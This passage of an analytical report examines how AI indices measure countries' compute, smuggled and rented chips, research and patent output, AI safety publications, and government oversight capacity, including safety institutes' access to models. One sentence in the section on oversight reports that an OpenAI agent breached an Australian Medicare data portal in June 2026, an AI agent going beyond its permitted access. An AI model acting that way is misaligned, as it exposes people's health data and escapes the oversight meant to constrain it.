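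Linpack is convenient, free and decades old, but it was designed for scientific computing. It uses 64-bit numbers, which suit weather forecasts and physics simulations. AI mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and some chips that are excellent for AI are slow at 64-bit work.

The bigger problem is that submission is voluntary. A company gains little from taking a large AI cluster offline to run a test and telling competitors how fast it is. Many of the largest private clusters are therefore missing. This omission matters more now because, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

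China has also largely stopped submitting new machines as American export controls have tightened. It had 226 of the 500 listed machines in June 2020 and 47 in June 2025. An index that uses the list would show Chinese computing power falling sharply while Chinese companies bought or built more than a million H100-equivalents. It would also make Germany and Japan, whose public research centres still submit their machines, look stronger in AI than they are.

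### Territory, owner and chip vendor

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish three levels of compute sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the compute it relies on. They ask whether the data centres are on the country's territory, whether domestic companies own them, and whether domestic companies supply the chips.

France's planned compute varies widely depending on whether it is counted by location, owner or chip vendor. The French total of 2.4 million H100-equivalents in the table above comes from four sites and assumes that companies build them all as planned. Three of the sites, with just under 1.1 million H100-equivalents between them, belong to Sesterce, a French cloud company. The fourth is a campus by Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in Britain. Counting only French-owned compute therefore cuts the total by more than half. According to Epoch AI, the chips at all four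 sites will probably come from Nvidia, in which case French chip vendors would supply none of the total.

The United States has a strong position in the location, ownership and supply of AI compute. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A similar share, 72%, is on American territory, but the two figures cover different chips because the five companies have data centres abroad and many other companies own chips in the United States. The American lead is even larger among chip vendors. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

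China is more self-sufficient than France, though much of its compute still comes from American-designed chips. Huawei now supplies more of the country's AI compute than Nvidia, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. One reason is that Nvidia paused official exports to China after the United States tightened controls on the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market.

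None of the three levels shows who uses the chips. Epoch AI points out that most developers of the most advanced models do not own the chips they use. A list of owners would therefore attribute much of the compute behind OpenAI's models to Microsoft or Oracle.

The government of the country where a data centre stands can send in inspectors or cut off the electricity, but other governments also have power over the data centre. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require American cloud companies to hand over data that they store abroad. The United States also claims authority over American chips after export. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, even if the data centre is in a third country, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule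 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing from the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

A data centre in Malaysia might belong to a Singaporean company, contain Nvidia chips and serve a Chinese customer. Malaysia can inspect the building, Singapore can regulate the owner, the United States can restrict the supply of chips, and China can regulate the customer. A national total that credits the chips only to Malaysia doesn't show that the other three countries also have some oversight.

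### Smuggled chips

The figures for China are especially uncertain because some of its chips arrive illegally. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers evade the restrictions by sending chips through other countries.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the volume of diverted chips in two ways. The first starts with chips that leave legal supply chains. Court documents and news reports describe cases involving almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 90% of that comes from two cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. The evidence in the Megaspeed case is indirect. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations have not been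 proven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

Estimating total smuggling from known cases requires a guess at what fraction becomes public. If 150,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were known, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and less than 200,000 at 80%. Epoch AI considers rates from 10% to 80% plausible and uses 25% as its middle value, partly because of evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

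The other method starts with sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal. The analysts multiply the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, they assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, compared with 530,000 from the supply-side method. The two estimates are reassuringly close, although both rely partly on the same news reports.

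The combined estimate is 660,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The known cases equal about a quarter of the compute that China made or imported legally, so the legal total must be around 1.2 million. Adding smuggled chips raises the total to about 1.9 million, with a range from 1.5 million to 2.8 million. Uncertainty about smuggling alone means that China's share of the world's AI compute could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%.

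Trade statistics suggest that smuggling is substantial. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). The gap with Taiwan is proportionally larger, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China.

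Part of the gap arises legitimately because Taiwan records the country it ships goods to, whereas China records the country that made them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's records and as an import from Taiwan in China's. The same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the machines must be AI servers because those from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000–450,000, far more than an ordinary server.

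They also estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At the ratio Epoch AI assumed for Atlanta, that would be around 1.5 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were B200s, and fewer if many were older models. That is near the top of Epoch AI's range, although chips that arrived in 2026 may explain some of the difference. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on chip supply and relies partly on private sources, so outsiders can check the trade figures but not the total.

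### Rented chips

Chinese companies can use chips without smuggling them by renting compute in other countries over the internet, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate and every count of chips on Chinese territory exclude this rented compute. According to BIS (2026), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, the new licence requirement is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on shipping chips to China.

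*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that the compute installed in the United States in 2027 will be about six times the compute available to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. It estimates that the ratio would rise to 12 if the United States cut off unlicensed remote access, stopped smuggling and withdrew permission to export Nvidia's H200 chip.

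If the American total stays the same, doubling the ratio means halving the compute available to Chinese companies, so about half of that compute in 2027 would depend on channels that the United States could try to close. These forecasts depend on how well the rules are enforced and how many chips China can make. An index that counts only chips in China could miss much of the compute that Chinese developers can use. Including the rest would add data centres that Beijing cannot inspect.

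## Publication and patent counts

Building AI takes skilled people as well as chips, and index publishers often judge the strength of a country's researchers and inventors by counting scientific papers and patents. Fattorini and colleagues (2024) include both counts in Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, citing economic research that uses them to measure a country's long-term ability to produce and sell new technology. Which country comes first can depend on the database a publisher chooses, what it counts as AI and how it assigns papers and patents to countries.

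### Finding the AI papers

The two long-established databases of scholarly articles, Web of Science and Scopus, are commercial products that favour Western countries and English-language journals. Stanford has used OpenAlex, a free database from the nonprofit OurResearch, since 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University merges several databases into a collection of more than 280 million articles, which it describes in *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*.

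The choice of database matters most for China. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, compared China's paper counts across all fields of science in three databases. Web of Science and Scopus showed steady growth. In OpenAlex, China's count matched that of the United States by 2011, then fell steeply until 2016. It fell because OpenAlex had taken 60–70% of its Chinese papers from CNKI, China's largest national database, and by 2016 was taking almost none. Since then the three databases have had nearly the same number of Chinese papers in English, so recent trends are more reliable, but the counts largely leave out work published only in Chinese.

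The simplest way to identify AI papers is to search for keywords. For its chapter on AI in the natural sciences, Stanford HAI searched Web of Science for terms such as "machine learning" and "neural network". Anyone with a subscription can repeat such a search, but it also finds papers that only mention a term in passing, and "neural network" can return studies of biological neurons.

Stanford bases its national counts on a classifier that sorts papers by topic, applied to the papers that OpenAlex labels as computer science. The classifier checks each title and abstract for direct mentions of research topics, then for words with related meanings, and then removes topics that don't fit with the others. This method gives about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, or 41% of all computer science papers.

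ETO's classifier finds more papers because it isn't limited to computer science. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 English-language articles on AI in medicine from 2019 to 2024, roughly 10% of all English-language AI research. That implies an average of about 330,000 AI articles a year, well above Stanford's total for 2024. A country whose hospitals do a lot of AI research could therefore do better in ETO's data than in Stanford's.

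### Crediting papers to countries

Publishers assign papers to countries by the authors' institutions, not their nationalities. A Chinese citizen at a university in Boston counts as American. Suppose two researchers in China and one in the United States write a paper together, and one of the Chinese researchers is the first author. The credit depends on the rule:

| Rule | China | United States |
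|---|---|---|
| Whole counting: one paper for every country with an author | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional counting: one paper divided equally among the authors | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| First-author counting: one paper for the first author's country | 1 | 0 |

The counting rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose a dataset contains three papers by Americans alone, two by Chinese researchers alone, and ten joint papers whose authors are one-third American and two-thirds Chinese. Under whole counting, the United States leads by 13 papers to 12. Under fractional counting, China leads by 8.7 to 6.3, and the total is 15, the actual number of papers.

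Stanford and ETO both use whole counting, which measures how many papers a country's researchers took part in and favours countries that collaborate a lot. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024) credits about 2,400 papers, with citations up to 2022, both to every author's country and to the first author's country alone. Counting only first authors lowers the American share from 45% to 35% and China's from 16% to 12%. It reduces the United Kingdom's share by about a third and Germany's by more than 40%.

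In Stanford's data, 39% of AI papers from 2024 had no known country, a jump that Stanford HAI thinks likely reflects changes in the underlying records. These papers still count toward the total, so they lower every country's share. China's published share is 17.8%, but it would be 29% if papers with no known country were excluded. The American share fell by three percentage points in the same year, and missing records may explain some of that decline.

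Leaving out papers whose country is unknown gives the right shares only if those papers are spread across countries like the rest. They probably aren't, because earlier research reviewed by Zheng and colleagues found that missing records particularly affected Chinese institutions.

### Counting patents

A patent gives its owner exclusive rights to an invention in one territory, so a company that wants protection in several needs a patent for each. Suppose a company in Shenzhen applies to patent a way to schedule AI chips in China, the United States and Europe. The Chinese office grants a patent in 2023 and the American office in 2024, while the European office is still examining its application. The company has three applications and two grants, but they all belong to one *patent family*, the set of filings that protect the same invention.

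Patent applications show activity sooner than grants, but no examiner has yet decided whether the idea is new. Granted patents have passed that test, but a grant can take years. Counts of patent families include an invention only once, even if its owner sought protection in several places.

Stanford counts patent families with at least one grant since 2010 and credits each to the office that granted a patent first. An invention made in Shenzhen therefore counts as American if the American office grants its patent before the Chinese office does. Stanford's national figures show where inventions were first patented, which is often but not always where they were made.

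Suppose another Shenzhen company patents a minor change to a photo app and applies only in China. That also counts as one family, the same as the chip scheduler. Applying abroad means paying for translators and lawyers, so companies are more likely to do it for inventions they expect to be valuable. A publisher could count only families with filings in two or more countries, which would remove the photo app. But this would also exclude good inventions from countries with large home markets, where owners may see no need for foreign patents.

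Counting patents at a single office favors the home country, because inventors tend to file at home first. An index that used only American patents would make the United States look stronger than it is. *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026*, a US government statistical series, includes both American patents and granted patent families from dozens of offices, according to Science-Metrix's *Patent and trademark indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026*.

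AI patents also cover a wide range of work. Stanford finds them by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, after machine translation where necessary, and by using the technical codes that patent offices assign. In Denmark, many of the patents it finds concern energy and wind power. They are evidence that Danish industry uses AI, but little evidence of whether Denmark could train a large language model.

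### The leader depends on the measure

The table gives the figures from Stanford's 2026 report. The percentages for papers include those with no known country in the total.

| Measure | China | United States | Europe | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Citations of AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | 19.5% | Not reported |
| 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 | 41 | 46 | United Kingdom 9, Germany 8, Switzerland 7 | 4 |
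| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Citations of AI patents by later patents, 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% | 4.2% | Not reported |

China leads on papers, citations and patents, while the United States leads on the most-cited papers and on citations of patents. Europe publishes more AI papers than the United States and is close to China on citations. India publishes slightly more papers than the United States but has very few patents.

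The American lead in the most-cited papers is shrinking. The United States contributed to 64 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2021 and China to 33. But chance can greatly affect counts from a list of only 100 papers. Australia went from 2 papers in 2023 to 14 in 2024, and its research is unlikely to have improved sevenfold in a year. A larger set of papers gives steadier results. ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which uses older data, covers the top 10% of papers by citations in each year and puts the United States' share at 36%, China's at 31% and Europe's at 19%.

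South Korea had the most AI patents relative to its population in 2024, with 14.3 per 100,000 people, compared with 7.0 in China and 4.7 in the United States. Luxembourg came second with 12.3, but that is only about 80 patents because it has fewer than 700,000 people.

The leading country also varies by topic. In ETO's data for 2019–2024, China leads the United States in research on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, by 19% to 18%. The United States leads in AI for medicine, by 21% to 15%.

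### Do the counts show who can build advanced AI?

The companies that build the most advanced models publish little about how they do it. Companies now release more than 90% of notable models, but they accounted for only 6 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so the six can't include all the papers that companies wrote with universities, and the actual drop may be smaller. Still, OpenAI, which released more notable models in 2025 than any other developer, is not among the 15 organisations that Stanford lists for highly cited papers.

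This secrecy probably affects the American figures most, because most of the largest training runs are American. A company may gain more by not publishing a paper that would reveal how to train a better model, in which case the paper count falls as the company's lead grows.

Incentives can also raise counts without any gain in ability. Many universities promote staff partly on how much they publish. Local governments in China subsidised patent applications for years, and Chinese companies need intellectual property to qualify for a tax break for high-tech firms. Governments may encourage filing to rise in a ranking. These rewards probably account for some of China's 74% share of AI patents.

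Patent citations seem to support the suspicion that many Chinese AI patents have little value. About 44% of Chinese AI patents had no citations ten years after publication, compared with 19% of American ones. However, citation habits differ between countries, and inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country. Stanford HAI notes that researchers dispute how well patent citations measure technological impact. American filings also cite Chinese patents often, and much more than Chinese filings cite American ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese patents are mostly worthless.

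Differences in language coverage probably make paper counts understate China's position in research and patent counts overstate it. Stanford's and ETO's paper counts cover research in English, so they leave out Chinese researchers who publish only in Chinese. Stanford's patent count includes translated Chinese patents, many of which may never have been filed in another country.

Both counts also lag behind current work. Stanford's 2026 report covers papers and patents only through 2024. Papers from late 2024 had little time to gather citations, so the list of the 100 most-cited papers will change. Most AI patents wait two to three years for their first citation. Because the largest AI training runs grow about fivefold a year, a ranking based on citations mainly reflects an earlier generation of AI.

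The counts still have some use. Writing an AI paper takes knowledge of the field, and a country with thousands of people who have that knowledge has an advantage that a count of its top models can miss. Paper counts can also help compare the many countries with few or no notable models. India has none on Stanford's chart for 2025, but it produces more AI papers than the United States.

A country's AI risk also depends on how many people there understand the technology. A group that wants to adapt an open-weight model for fraud or cyberattacks needs such people but not a giant data centre, and a regulator needs them to test models. Paper counts are a reasonable but rough indicator of how many there are, though ETO advises against drawing general conclusions about countries from research output alone.

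### Counting AI safety papers

Several indices count papers on AI safety separately, as evidence that a country takes the dangers seriously. This research has no standard category, so each publisher has to define it. ETO's definition covers research on making AI systems work as intended, with few harmful side effects, in real-world use. This includes work on protection against malicious inputs, explanations of AI decisions, unwanted bias, monitoring, and alignment with human values. The definition usually excludes privacy-preserving machine learning, research agendas, and studies of indirect effects, such as whether AI could destabilise governments.

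ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes how the team turned this definition into a count:

1. Staff read a sample of articles and marked which ones met the definition.
2. The team wrote simple rules for spotting safety papers, based on keywords and other clues such as the year of publication. It kept only rules that were right for at least 74% of the articles they picked out.
3. The rules together gave rough labels to a much larger set of articles.
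4. The team trained a classifier on those labels, tested it and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in the collection.

ETO calls the results estimates because reasonable people could draw the boundary elsewhere and the classifier makes mistakes. The latest figures, from ETO's *AI safety*, cover 2019 to 2024 and use whole counting. The last column covers only the most-cited 10% of safety papers.

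| Country | Safety papers | Share of all safety papers | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of the most-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |

The United States leads on both measures, and its lead is larger among the most-cited papers. China's output is growing much faster. India's growth rate is very high because it started from very few papers. Indian articles average 13 citations each, compared with 48 for American articles.

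Trends across editions are less trustworthy. The American share was 40% for 2017–2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, 30% for 2018–2023 and 21% for 2019–2024, while China's stayed at 12%. These figures can't support the conclusion that American safety research collapsed. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the total for 2018–2023 at about 45,000 papers, so a 30% share is about 13,500 American papers. The next edition replaced 2018 with 2024, when American researchers published more than in 2018, yet its American total was only 11,829.

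The change must therefore come largely from how the data were compiled. Between those editions, ETO corrected the countries listed for many authors, stopped using Web of Science and changed how it assigns papers to fields. It warned that this would lower some publication counts. An index that compared the editions directly could lower the United States' score because of these changes.

Publication counts depend even more on how the topic is defined. ETO estimated that safety papers made up about 2% of AI research in 2018–2023. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) put papers on AI governance, a category that includes safety themes, at 14% of AI publications in 2024. Part of the gap comes from the different years, but most of it probably comes from the broader definition.

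Other methods rank the top countries in a broadly similar order. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), which assigns each paper to its corresponding author's country, finds the most AI governance research in the United States, followed by China, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some of its categories contain only a handful of papers, so small differences in those categories mean little.

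Even a perfect count of safety papers would be weak evidence that a country's AI is safe, because the people who write them are often not the people who build the most powerful models. Carnegie Mellon University and Tsinghua University have the most papers in ETO's data. The ten companies with the most papers include Bosch, a German maker of car parts and household appliances, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic do a lot of safety research, but they publish much of it on their own websites, which databases of scholarly articles may not cover.

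Developers in any country can use a published method, and those in the country where it originated may ignore it, so a country's publication count doesn't show whether its own developers use the methods. To know whether a company's models are safe, a regulator would need to see how the company tested them and what it did about the problems it found. Fattorini and colleagues (2024) note that Stanford's count of conference papers on responsible AI doesn't show how far businesses put responsible AI into practice, and they gave the responsible AI pillar a lower weight because its data are so limited.

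## Measures of government readiness and oversight

Governments can require developers to use published safety research, which developers can otherwise ignore. Four indices score how well prepared governments are: the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, the AGILE Index, the Global Index for AI Safety and the Global Index on Responsible AI. Their publishers mostly record the policies governments have written and the institutions they have set up, because these are much easier to find out about than whether an official can make a company give access to its models.

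### Three kinds of evidence

A regulator may suspect that a company released a voice-cloning model without testing whether fraudsters could use it. To find out, the regulator needs a law that lets it demand any test results, staff who understand them, and courts that will enforce the demand if the company refuses.

The simplest evidence is whether a country has a particular document or body, such as an AI law, a national strategy or a safety institute. Anyone can repeat the check, and it leaves little room for opinion. It can also show that the regulator has the law it needs, if someone reads the law instead of just counting it. But the check cannot distinguish between countries that all pass it. Zeng and colleagues found that all 40 countries in the AGILE Index had published a national AI strategy. According to Stanford HAI, strategies are now spreading fastest among countries that had no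 formal AI policy five years ago, so larger samples may soon have the same problem.

Ratings by experts or officials can cover what governments do as well as what their laws and policies say. For example, a local researcher could find out whether the regulator has ever asked a company for its test results. However, some researchers are stricter than others, and officials who fill in a questionnaire are assessing their own work. Governments can also decline to answer. Germany and the United States have no AI score in the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* because they did not take part in the survey it is based on. The survey covers governments' own use of AI, so even complete answers would reveal little about how they supervise companies.

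General governance scores measure how well a state works overall. The best known are the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which combine other organisations' ratings of matters such as the rule of law, corruption and the quality of regulation. UCLA's *Data Critique* lists them among the sources for the 2024 Oxford Insights index. The indicators are good evidence of whether courts would back a regulator, but they don't cover AI, and a country with excellent courts may not employ anyone who can test a model. Rich countries also tend to score well on general governance, so an index that relies on these scores partly measures wealth.

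### Oxford Insights and the meaning of 100 points

Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index scores each country from 0 to 100 on its government's capacity to use AI to benefit the public. The index had 39 indicators in 2023 (*Government AI Readiness Index 2023*, 2024), and the 2025 edition has 69 in six pillars.

The six pillars do not count equally. The published totals for eight countries, including the United States, France, Brazil and Peru, match their pillar scores to within 0.01 points if AI infrastructure and "development and diffusion" count for 25% each, governance and public sector adoption for 15% each, and policy capacity and resilience for 10% each. Half of the score therefore depends on factors such as computing power, data, skilled workers and the maturity of the AI industry, which are closer to development capacity than to oversight capacity. The United States ranks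 first overall, but if only the other four pillars counted, with the same relative weights, Denmark would rank first and the United States fifth.

Four countries score 100 on policy capacity: the United Kingdom, Australia, Serbia and Egypt. The table shows their other scores from Iida and colleagues. The overall scores for Australia, Serbia and Egypt are calculated from the weights above.

| Pillar (weight) | United Kingdom | Australia | Serbia | Egypt |
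|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity (10%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Governance (15%) | 92.3 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 67.5 |
| AI infrastructure (25%) | 72.5 | 70.0 | 52.8 | 47.7 |
| Public sector adoption (15%) | 68.9 | 82.7 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| Development and diffusion (25%) | 68.5 | 62.7 | 35.8 | 47.7 |
| Resilience (10%) | 83.3 | 82.9 | 44.4 | 61.1 |
| Overall | 77.8 | 75.7 | 61.0 | 59.1 |
| Rank | 3 | 9 | 40 | 52 |

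A perfect score for policy capacity adds only 10 points to a country's total. Egypt has a clear national plan for AI but ranks low overall because every country above it has a higher score for AI infrastructure, which counts for much more.

The difference in governance scores is more relevant to oversight, with Egypt 25 points behind the United Kingdom. This pillar covers governance principles, how the public sector puts them into practice, and whether the regulatory environment can adapt to AI, but it does not measure the power to restrain companies. Oxford Insights also accepts "soft law", meaning guidance and voluntary programmes, as an alternative to legislation, because governments can reach similar goals in different ways. That is reasonable for an index of readiness to use AI, but a statute is much more useful than a set of principles to a regulator facing an uncooperative company.

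Scores also depend on what outsiders can see. China scores 49 on public sector adoption and Albania 69, but Albania's government is unlikely to use AI more than China's. Iida and colleagues say their index probably understates China, partly because China's government initiatives are not very transparent.

Anyone citing the 2025 edition of the Government AI Readiness Index also has to check the version, because Oxford Insights published incorrect scores in December 2025 and replaced them in January 2026. Egypt's 51st place, reported in Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*, comes from the earlier version. Some countries moved further than Egypt. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported the Philippines in 49th place and South Korea in 8th, but they are 43rd and 5th in the corrected ranking.

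### The AGILE Index

The AGILE Index starts from the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development". A country with a large AI industry needs more governance than one with hardly any. The 2025 edition has four pillars:

- AI development level covers research, infrastructure and industry.
- Governance environment covers AI incidents and the general quality of government.
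- Governance instruments covers strategies, laws and participation in international bodies.
- Governance effectiveness covers matters such as public trust in AI, the inclusion of vulnerable groups online, the openness of a country's models and the amount of research on AI governance.

The last pillar includes public trust, which is weak evidence that governance works. People may trust AI because a regulator has made it safe or because they have not yet heard about the problems. The second explanation is plausible, since awareness, trust and optimism about AI tend to be lower in richer countries. The pillar also covers women's share of AI researchers, which is worth tracking but does not show whether a government can stop a dangerous product.

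The environment pillar has a similar weakness. Countries gain points for having fewer AI incidents. The poorer countries in the index average 72 on the pillar and the rich ones 71, and some of the poorer countries' score must reflect lower use of AI. A government with better oversight could also lose points because it finds and publishes more incidents.

The total score only loosely reflects the principle behind the index. Development and governance both add to it, so a country's total rises when its AI industry grows, even if its governance stays the same. Zeng and colleagues follow the principle more closely when they sort the countries into four types by pillar score. They call France, South Korea and Canada "governance overachievers" because their governance is stronger than their AI development. Ireland, Israel and New Zealand are "governance shortfallers", even though Ireland has the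 highest governance score of all 195 countries in the Oxford Insights index. Comparing pillars this way could also be a starting point for assessing risk.

China came first in 2025 and the United States second, the reverse of the previous edition. The United States fell mainly because it repealed Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI. An executive order is easy to score because it is either in force or not. Companies' safety practices, and American officials' ability to check them, probably changed much less on the day of the repeal.

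The publishers are mostly Chinese research institutions, and the Beijing city government and a national science programme funded the work. These ties alone are not a reason to dismiss the result. The same researchers put the United States ahead of China in their AI safety index, published five months earlier.

### The Global Index for AI Safety

This February 2025 index covers the same 40 countries but focuses on safety. It has 12 dimensions in six pillars: the governance environment, national safety institutions, laws and policy frameworks, research, international participation, and preparation for threats to human existence. The United States scores highest (76.0), followed by the United Kingdom (74.6), China (72.7) and South Korea (70.3), while Peru scores lowest (15.8).

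Having a safety institution seems to strongly affect a country's rank in the index. The index lists institutions in nine countries, and eight of them hold the top eight places. The ninth, Argentina, ranks 13th. Its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security is listed with the British and American safety institutes, but it is a police unit that uses AI to catch criminals rather than a body that checks whether AI is safe. The source cited for it is a government notice about new tools for fighting cybercrime. Argentina has no law or policy framework in the index and took part in none of the ten international initiatives it tracks, yet it ranks just ahead of Italy, which took part in four.

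The evidence on laws has similar problems. The *Global Index for AI Safety* credits 14 countries with laws or regulations related to AI safety, but most of these are about cybersecurity. The American entry is a Senate bill from the 114th Congress (2015–2016), and South Africa's is a cybercrime bill from 2017. The text names New Zealand as one of nine countries with both a law and a policy framework, but the appendix lists no law for New Zealand and both for Singapore. The publishers acknowledge that laws aimed specifically at AI safety are scarce.

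Government plans make up 60% of the pillar on existential threats, and no government had a plan. The other 40% comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, gave companies for their safety strategies. Only the United States, the United Kingdom and China had a graded company, and the best grade was a D+ for Anthropic. Countries could therefore earn points only by being home to a leading developer, even one with a poor safety strategy, and those are the countries where a serious accident is most likely to start.

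### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI has the strongest evidence on practice. For the second edition, published in 2026, the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, hired a local expert in each of 135 countries. The experts collected more than 68,000 data points covering November 2023 to September 2025. The index's three pillars are government policy, the work of civil society, and enabling conditions. Its topics range from labour rights and gender equality to safety.

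For the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, experts recorded whether a country had a law, strategy or guideline on a topic, and separately whether there was evidence that it had been put into practice. They found such evidence for only 55% of the frameworks in force, and for 45% in poorer countries (the "Global South"). The share of frameworks that are effective may be lower, because a training programme or a public consultation can count as implementation.

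Of 215 recent AI governance frameworks, 164 are not legally binding. The non-binding share is 78% in Global South countries and 42% in richer countries. African countries have put about 66% of their frameworks on labour and skills into practice, but only about 20% of those on ethics and sustainability.

National AI strategies have spread quickly. In the first edition, the Global Center on AI Governance (2024) counted them in 39% of 138 countries, and in the second it found a national policy or equivalent framework in 54% of 135. The two definitions may differ, which could explain some of the rise.

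Norway leads the ranking with 74.7 points, ahead of Italy and Ireland. The United States has 53.3 and China 43.6. Of the four countries that Oxford Insights scores at 100 for policy capacity, only the United Kingdom and Australia do notably well here. The United Kingdom is 7th, and Australia has 56.4, the best score in Oceania. The other two are Egypt and Serbia. Egypt has 41.3, above the world average of about 35 but far below the leaders, and Serbia is not in the top 15.

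The index is mainly about human rights, and much of it covers governments' own use of AI. This is valuable because a state can cause harm itself. The experts found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries, and only 18% of countries require their agencies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use. But a high score does not show that a country could supervise a company like OpenAI. Norway was not among the four countries whose developers had trained models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, so its regulators have had little opportunity to supervise such a company.

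### Safety institutes and their access to models

Governments have set up AI safety or security institutes to test advanced models. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023, and ten other countries have since created similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The British AI Security Institute (AISI) has found dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before their release, and several other national institutes use its testing software. AISI has also attracted skilled engineers, although it pays less than private companies.

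But AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It depends on the goodwill of developers, most of which are American. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and concerned models launched on 22 September. The institute regained access after 17 days.

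The United Kingdom would have scored "yes" throughout those 17 days on an indicator of whether a country has a safety institute. Indicators of staff or funding would not have shown the gap either. Only a record of which models the institute had tested, and when, would have shown it.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, assesses new models for the US government. An Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), describes the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the PBS News version, *AP sources* (2026). This link could help the centre, since companies seem to do what the White House asks,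 but it also makes it harder to trust that the centre would publish an inconvenient result.

The American rules for testing AI models are voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had finalised them in August 2026 but had still not released them in September. At that point, an index publisher could record that the rules existed but not what they required.

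There is little independent checking outside the institutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by evaluators they choose. This is an overstatement, given AISI's findings, but it is nearly true for models that no government institute has tested.

Australia's resilience score, which covers monitoring for new threats to national security, was 82.9, the fourth highest in the world, but it does not show how quickly the country would learn about an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The score may well be fair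 as a comparison with other countries, most of which would probably have heard no sooner.

Funding for oversight is the hardest thing to determine. Iida and colleagues report that many countries have an AI strategy but no dedicated AI funding. The amounts they cite are mostly for developing and using AI, such as the 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million) Ethiopia has set aside. Their findings on Sub-Saharan Africa suggest that supervision comes late in the process. Thirteen countries there commit to monitoring AI risks in their strategies, but only four include a detailed method for assessing those risks.

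### State laws and the European Union

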